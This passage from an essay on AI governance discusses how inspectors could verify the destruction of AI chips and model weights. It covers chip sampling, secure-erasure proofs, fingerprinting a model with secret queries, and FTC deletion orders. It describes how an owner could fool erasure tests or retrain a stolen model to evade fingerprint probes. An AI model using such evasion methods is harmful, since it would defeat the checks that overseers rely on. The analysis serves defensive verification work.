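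The checks also started late. Deliveries began in June 1995, and about a third of the shipments made by the end of 1998 left Russia before the checks applied at the plants involved. The three blending plants got continuous monitors in February 1999, March 2003 and October 2004. Before Novouralsk got its monitor, inspectors there relied partly on samples from the pipes. Russian technicians had taken 11 samples by October 1998, and the United States paid $124,391 for the analysis.

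GAO reports that the United States deliberately accepted the unchecked shipments to get the uranium out of Russia quickly. That was reasonable for uranium, and would be for chips, because a buyer can test them on arrival. It would be a poor choice for weights, because testing the delivered file will not show whether the seller kept a copy.

Payment helped the Americans get better access. In October 1996 Russia agreed to let inspectors use portable detectors, see stored weapon parts and install the continuous monitors, in return for a $100 million advance on future deliveries. But installing the first monitor took two more years, partly because Russian regulators had to license it. A buyer of AI chips should settle the inspectors' rights and equipment in the contract, before paying most of the money.

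### Counting the chips and testing a sample

Suppose the manufacturer's sales records list 10,000 chips, but inspectors find only 9,870 of the serial numbers in the data centre. The owner has receipts for 90 chips returned to the manufacturer under warranty, which leaves 40 unexplained. Those 40 chips are enough to run two copies of a trillion-weight model, at 16 H100s each, so the inspectors should keep looking.

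A seller could also put an H100's label on a cheaper card. An inspector could check for this with a timed calculation that only a real H100 can finish fast enough, which would play the role of the radiation detector. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) tested several tasks of this kind, including large matrix multiplications and a check of whether data is really in the chip's own memory. The tasks were designed to measure how busy a chip is, not whether it is genuine, and the paper describes the results as indicators, not proofs. But it also assumes that the owner might have tampered with the whole machine, so an inspector who plugs the chip into a trusted computer has an easier job.

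Testing every chip this way would take time, so inspectors might test a random sample. If a fraction *f* of a large consignment is fake, the chance that a sample of *n* chips contains at least one fake is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 1% of the chips are fake and inspectors test a sample of 300, the chance that they find at least one fake is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. The size of the consignment makes little difference as long as it is much larger than the sample. The table gives results for a consignment of 10,000 chips when inspectors do not test the same chip twice.

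| Fakes among 10,000 chips | Chance that testing 300 finds one | Chips to test for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | Almost 100% | 59 |
| 100 | 95% | 294 |
| 16 | 39% | About 1,700 |
| 1 | 3% | 9,500 |

Sampling is therefore good at catching a seller who cheats for money. At the earlier example's estimated price of $14,700 per chip, a seller who replaced 1% of the consignment would gain about $1.5 million but have a 95% chance of getting caught. Sampling is much worse at catching someone who wants only enough chips to run one stolen model. Scanning a label takes seconds, so inspectors should scan every chip and use sampling only for the slower test.

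The calculation assumes that the inspectors choose the sample after the seller has packed the consignment, and that the test never misses a fake. If the test detects only 80% of fakes, the chance of catching a 1% fraud falls from 95% to 91%. If the inspectors find any fake, they should test the whole consignment at the seller's expense.

### From the rack to the shredder

The inspectors' routine for weapon parts would work for moving chips. They would scan the chips as workers packed them, seal the crates, escort or track them, check the seals on arrival, and then rescan a random selection of chips. They should also look inside the supposedly empty racks and crates at the old site, just as the inspectors in Russia measured containers that should have been empty.

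At the destruction site, an inspector scans each chip as it goes into the shredder, while a camera records the serial number. The shredder has to break up the processor itself, because a skilled repairer can move an intact processor from a smashed circuit board to a new one. Weighing the debris gives a rough check that workers did not divert any chips between the scanner and the shredder.

The certificate of destruction should list the serial numbers, date, place and method, and both the operator and an independent witness should sign it. A certificate from the contractor alone is weak evidence, because the contractor could make far more by reselling working equipment than by scrapping it. In 2020 Apple sued a Canadian recycling company, alleging that about 100,000 devices it had sent for destruction had been resold. Apple had noticed that many of them were still connecting to mobile networks.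 A resold AI chip in a private data centre would probably not be detected this way, so an independent witness matters more for chips than for devices like Apple's.

### Broken chips

McNulty gives a failure rate of about 9% a year, which means about 900 chips break each year in a cluster of 10,000. Under the MIRI draft treaty, broken chips count as working until they are certified destroyed. This rule is sensible, because otherwise an owner could hide working chips by reporting them as broken.

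Broken chips are harder to check because a broken H100 and a broken cheaper card both fail the timed test. Inspectors would have to X-ray some of them or take them apart. Honest owners may also have thrown broken chips away without recording it, and their accounts would look the same as those of an owner who had hidden chips. If the buyer allowed 2% of chips to be unaccounted for, 200 could disappear from a cluster of 10,000, enough to run 12 copies of a trillion-weight model.

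A contract could reduce the gap by paying the owner a small sum for each broken chip and deducting the full price of a working chip for each one that is missing. The owner would then have a reason to search the storeroom. The sum for a broken chip must stay below the price of scrap chips elsewhere, or the owner could profit by buying scrap chips and handing them in.

### Keeping the chips and checking their use

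Reusing chips costs much less than destroying them, but destruction is easier to verify because it happens once. If the government moves the chips to its own data centre, guards and regular counts may be enough. If the chips stay with a company or state that the government distrusts, its inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing, which is hard to check on current hardware. Monfared and colleagues point out that the H100 has no tamper-proof log, and that whoever controls the host computer can reset or forge the chip's activity counters.

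Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast links to each other but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link would carry a chatbot's text but not the much larger flow of data that chips exchange when many groups train one model together. This would need only minor changes to existing technology, plus access for inspectors. But 128 chips are more than enough to run a stolen model, so the limit would help prevent large training runs but not the misuse of a finished model.

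Inspectors could also record the traffic between chips, an approach that *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) develops. Owners would not want to hand over these records, because they contain business secrets and customers' data. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes that the owner keep the records and give the inspectors only signed digital fingerprints of them. The inspectors could later ask to see a random selection in a secure environment. If the owner had changed a record in the meantime, it would no longer match its fingerprint.

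These methods are not ready for use between rivals. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) expect that owners will be able to get around the technical checks until substantial further research is done. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more hopeful and says that checks on data centres could work within a few years if governments make a serious effort. Until such checks work, a buyer that cannot move the chips to a place it controls has a good reason to shred them.

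### How a computer can prove that it has erased its memory

Weights need different checks from chips, but a buyer can still use physical methods if the seller hands over its machines. An AI chip's working memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off, so the weights survive mainly on disks, which workers can remove and shred.

Somebody has to make sure that the data are destroyed. Morgan Stanley, an American bank, hired a moving company to dispose of old servers and drives, though the company had no experience of destroying data. Some of the devices turned up on an auction site with customers' data still on them. In 2022 the bank agreed to pay a $35 million penalty.

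A proof of secure erasure is for cases in which the owner keeps the machines. samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, a post for the engineering firm Amodo Design, describes a version for AI servers:

1. The owner declares every device that has memory. The machines then start up with a minimal operating system, which leaves as much memory as possible free to overwrite.
2. The inspectors send enough random data to fill the memory, or a short random number from which the machines calculate the filling.
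3. The machines write the filling over everything in the declared memory.
4. The inspectors ask for the contents of randomly chosen locations and allow only a very short time for each answer.
5. If the answers are correct and arrive in time, the filling must occupy the memory, so the old contents cannot still be there.

The last step works because random data cannot be compressed. Suppose a server has 15 terabytes of storage and its owner secretly keeps a one-terabyte model there. Only 14 terabytes of the random data will fit, so each question has a 1 in 15 chance of landing on a missing part. The owner's chance of answering 100 questions correctly is (14/15)^100, or about 0.1%. In a rack with 500 terabytes, the model takes up only 0.2% of the space. By the same arithmetic as for fake chips, the inspectors would then need about 1,500 questions for a 95% chance of catching the owner.

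Sending 500 terabytes over a fast link takes two to three hours, so the post favors having the machines calculate the filling. A dishonest owner could then delete part of the filling and recalculate it when the inspectors ask for it. To prevent this, the method makes each piece depend on earlier pieces, so that recalculating one takes many steps. In the tests, the main processor could do about 40,900 steps in the millisecond allowed for an answer, but recalculating a missing piece would take at least 65,536. The inspectors need to know how fast the owner's processors are, because an owner with a hidden processor twice as fast could cheat at these settings.

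### The assumptions behind the proof

A proof of secure erasure works only if the owner has declared all the memory in the machine, because a hidden disk could still hold the weights. The machines also have to erase all their memory at once, or the owner could move the model onto a disk that had already been wiped.

A device could also pass the check by deleting the filling and fetching the answers from another computer. Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, trace the first such method to 2010 and note that for years all of them assumed the device was cut off from outsiders. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (2024) drops this assumption by setting strict time limits, so that answers from a distant computer arrive too late. Amodo Design's method for calculating the filling comes from this work.

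Some methods guarantee the erasure of only part of the memory. Gil-Pons and colleagues describe one that covers only 1/32 of it. In their example for one of the 2024 methods, the guarantee covers 90% of a tiny memory. That percentage would not be enough on a 15-terabyte server, because the remaining 1.5 terabytes could hold the whole trillion-weight model. The guarantee would have to cover more than 93% to leave too little room for it.

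These methods were designed to remove malicious software from cheap devices, a task for which overwriting is enough. Their designers also don't claim that the methods stop a forensic laboratory from recovering traces of old data. A solid-state disk has spare storage that ordinary programs cannot reach, so shredding the disk is safer.

### Tests on AI hardware

Tests of secure erasure on AI servers have only just begun. Gil-Pons and colleagues tested seven methods, but only on three small devices with at most 440 kilobytes of memory, where the methods took up to several seconds. samdorey describes a test on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, that erased an attached disk and more than 1,900 of the computer's 2,000 megabytes of working memory.

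The same project measured how fast a server with H200 chips, a successor to the H100, could compute the data used to fill the memory. The simplest version would have needed more than 60 hours for 130 gigabytes, because the machine has to compute about 2,000 times as much data as it keeps. Splitting the memory into sections was far faster. The project estimates that wiping the working memory of one tray of GB200s, a newer Nvidia system, would take about 43 minutes.

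Disks are much slower. A one-terabyte disk advertised at 4,000 megabytes a second slowed to less than 200 after the first 12 gigabytes, and filling it took about an hour and 35 minutes. At that rate, filling the 15 terabytes in a GB200 system would take more than 24 hours. This is too slow for frequent checks on a working data centre but would hardly matter for a single sale. Replacing the disks and shredding the old ones would be even cheaper.

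The 43-minute figure is an extrapolation. The project corrected its first results because they left out part of the security requirement, and it has not yet worked out how to wipe the memory in network switches. Nobody appears to have completed a full proof on a rack of AI servers, so a buyer in late 2026 should treat the method as promising but unfinished.

Nvidia's chips can already clear their own memory. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) explains that in the company's confidential-computing mode, a security processor on the chip checks a signed command and then writes zeros over memory that a program has released. This helps stop the next customer on the same machine from reading leftover data. But an outsider checking that weights are gone has to trust the chip, and Monfared and colleagues cite work that broke this mode at low cost.

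### Copies on undeclared machines

Even a perfect proof of erasure covers only the declared machines. Suppose the inspectors think there is a 10% chance that a seller has hidden a copy somewhere else. If the seller wipes every declared machine and passes the test, the chance is still 10%, because the seller would have passed with or without a hidden copy.

Better technology for monitoring data centres does not solve this problem either. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* and *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* both leave undeclared computers out of their scope. The second paper calls these computers a very important problem that politics is more likely to solve than technology. Inspectors therefore have to rely on indirect evidence from people, records and the behaviour of models in use.

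Baker and colleagues recommend whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and work by intelligence agencies. The first two are fairly simple and have precedents, but how well they work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Suppose ten employees would know about any hidden copy, and each would have an independent 20% chance of revealing it. The chance that all ten would stay silent is 0.8^10, or about 11%. If nobody reports a copy, the inspectors can lower their estimate of the chance that one exists from 10% to about 1%. If only one employee would know, silence lowers the estimate only to about 8%.

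A single engineer with a copy of the weights on a drive is therefore the hardest case. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for projects that use thousands of chips for several months and so involve many people, but someone running a stolen model on 16 chips doesn't need a large team.

Access logs can narrow the search for remaining copies by showing who downloaded the weights. Inspectors can ask each of those people what happened to the file and check the answers against the records of their laptops and drives. It is best to copy the logs before telling the staff about the sale, so that nobody has time to edit them.

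Inspectors can also watch for copies of the model in use. Before the erasure, they could give the model several hundred unusual questions and record its answers, including the probability it assigned to each possible next word. If a suspicious service appeared later, they could give it the same questions. A close match would suggest that the service was running a copy, and inspectors could make the comparison without keeping the dangerous weights. They would have to keep the questions secret, because anyone who knew them could train the model to answer differently.

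Extra training may change a copy's answers, and a distilled model may give answers similar to the original's. The method also needs a service that outsiders can query. A criminal group or an intelligence agency that used the model privately might reveal it only through its attacks, and those could look like the work of another model or of skilled people. If no copy turns up for a year, that is some evidence against a commercial leak, but very little evidence against private use.

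### Models that US regulators ordered companies to delete

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has already ordered companies to delete models, though because they were built with misused personal data and not because they were dangerous. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* explains that a model is partly a product of the data it learned from, so deleting only the data would let the company keep the benefit.

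The FTC first used the remedy in 2019, against the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica, according to Student Privacy Compass' *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time*. The best-documented case is Everalbum, which ran a photo app and had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. A 2021 settlement gave the company 90 days to delete every model and algorithm it had developed with the improperly obtained data.

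In January 2022 the company, by then called Paravision, reported to the FTC that it had done so. The law firm Mintz (2024) takes this report to show that FTC orders have led to the destruction of algorithms. Paravision probably did delete them, since a false report could have brought heavy penalties. But the evidence is the company's own statement, and there is no sign that inspectors searched its servers. Paravision also stayed in the facial recognition business, so an outsider would have struggled to tell whether its later models drew on the deleted ones.

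Later settlements widened the remedy. In 2022 Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children, and its parent company had to pay $1.5 million and delete any models they had built with children's data. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) says the FTC may be making this a standard penalty even where models are not the real issue. In 2023 the FTC proposed similar terms for Amazon's Ring, which makes security cameras, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Algorithm disgorgement*. *FTC's Rite Aid Order* reports that the agency's December 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain over facial surveillance extended the deletion requirement to third parties.

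Relying on companies' own reports is more acceptable in these cases than it would be for a dangerous model. The FTC wanted to stop companies from profiting from data they should not have had, and a firm that secretly kept a model would find it hard to sell it openly. A copy forgotten on an old backup would do little harm, whereas a forgotten copy of a model that can break into critical systems could do far more.

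The FTC cases are still useful for drafting an order. The lawyers Gesser, Rubin and Gressel warn that a deletion order may have to cover several models, because one model's outputs often serve as inputs for others. An order against a dangerous AI model should likewise cover its checkpoints and any models distilled from it. As in the Rite Aid settlement, it should also cover copies held by outside companies. It should let inspectors examine the logs, question staff and watch the disks being shredded, rather than rely on a letter confirming deletion. The deadline would have to be much shorter than Everalbum's 90 days, because in the earlier example of the start-up, a comparable model was free to download after five months.
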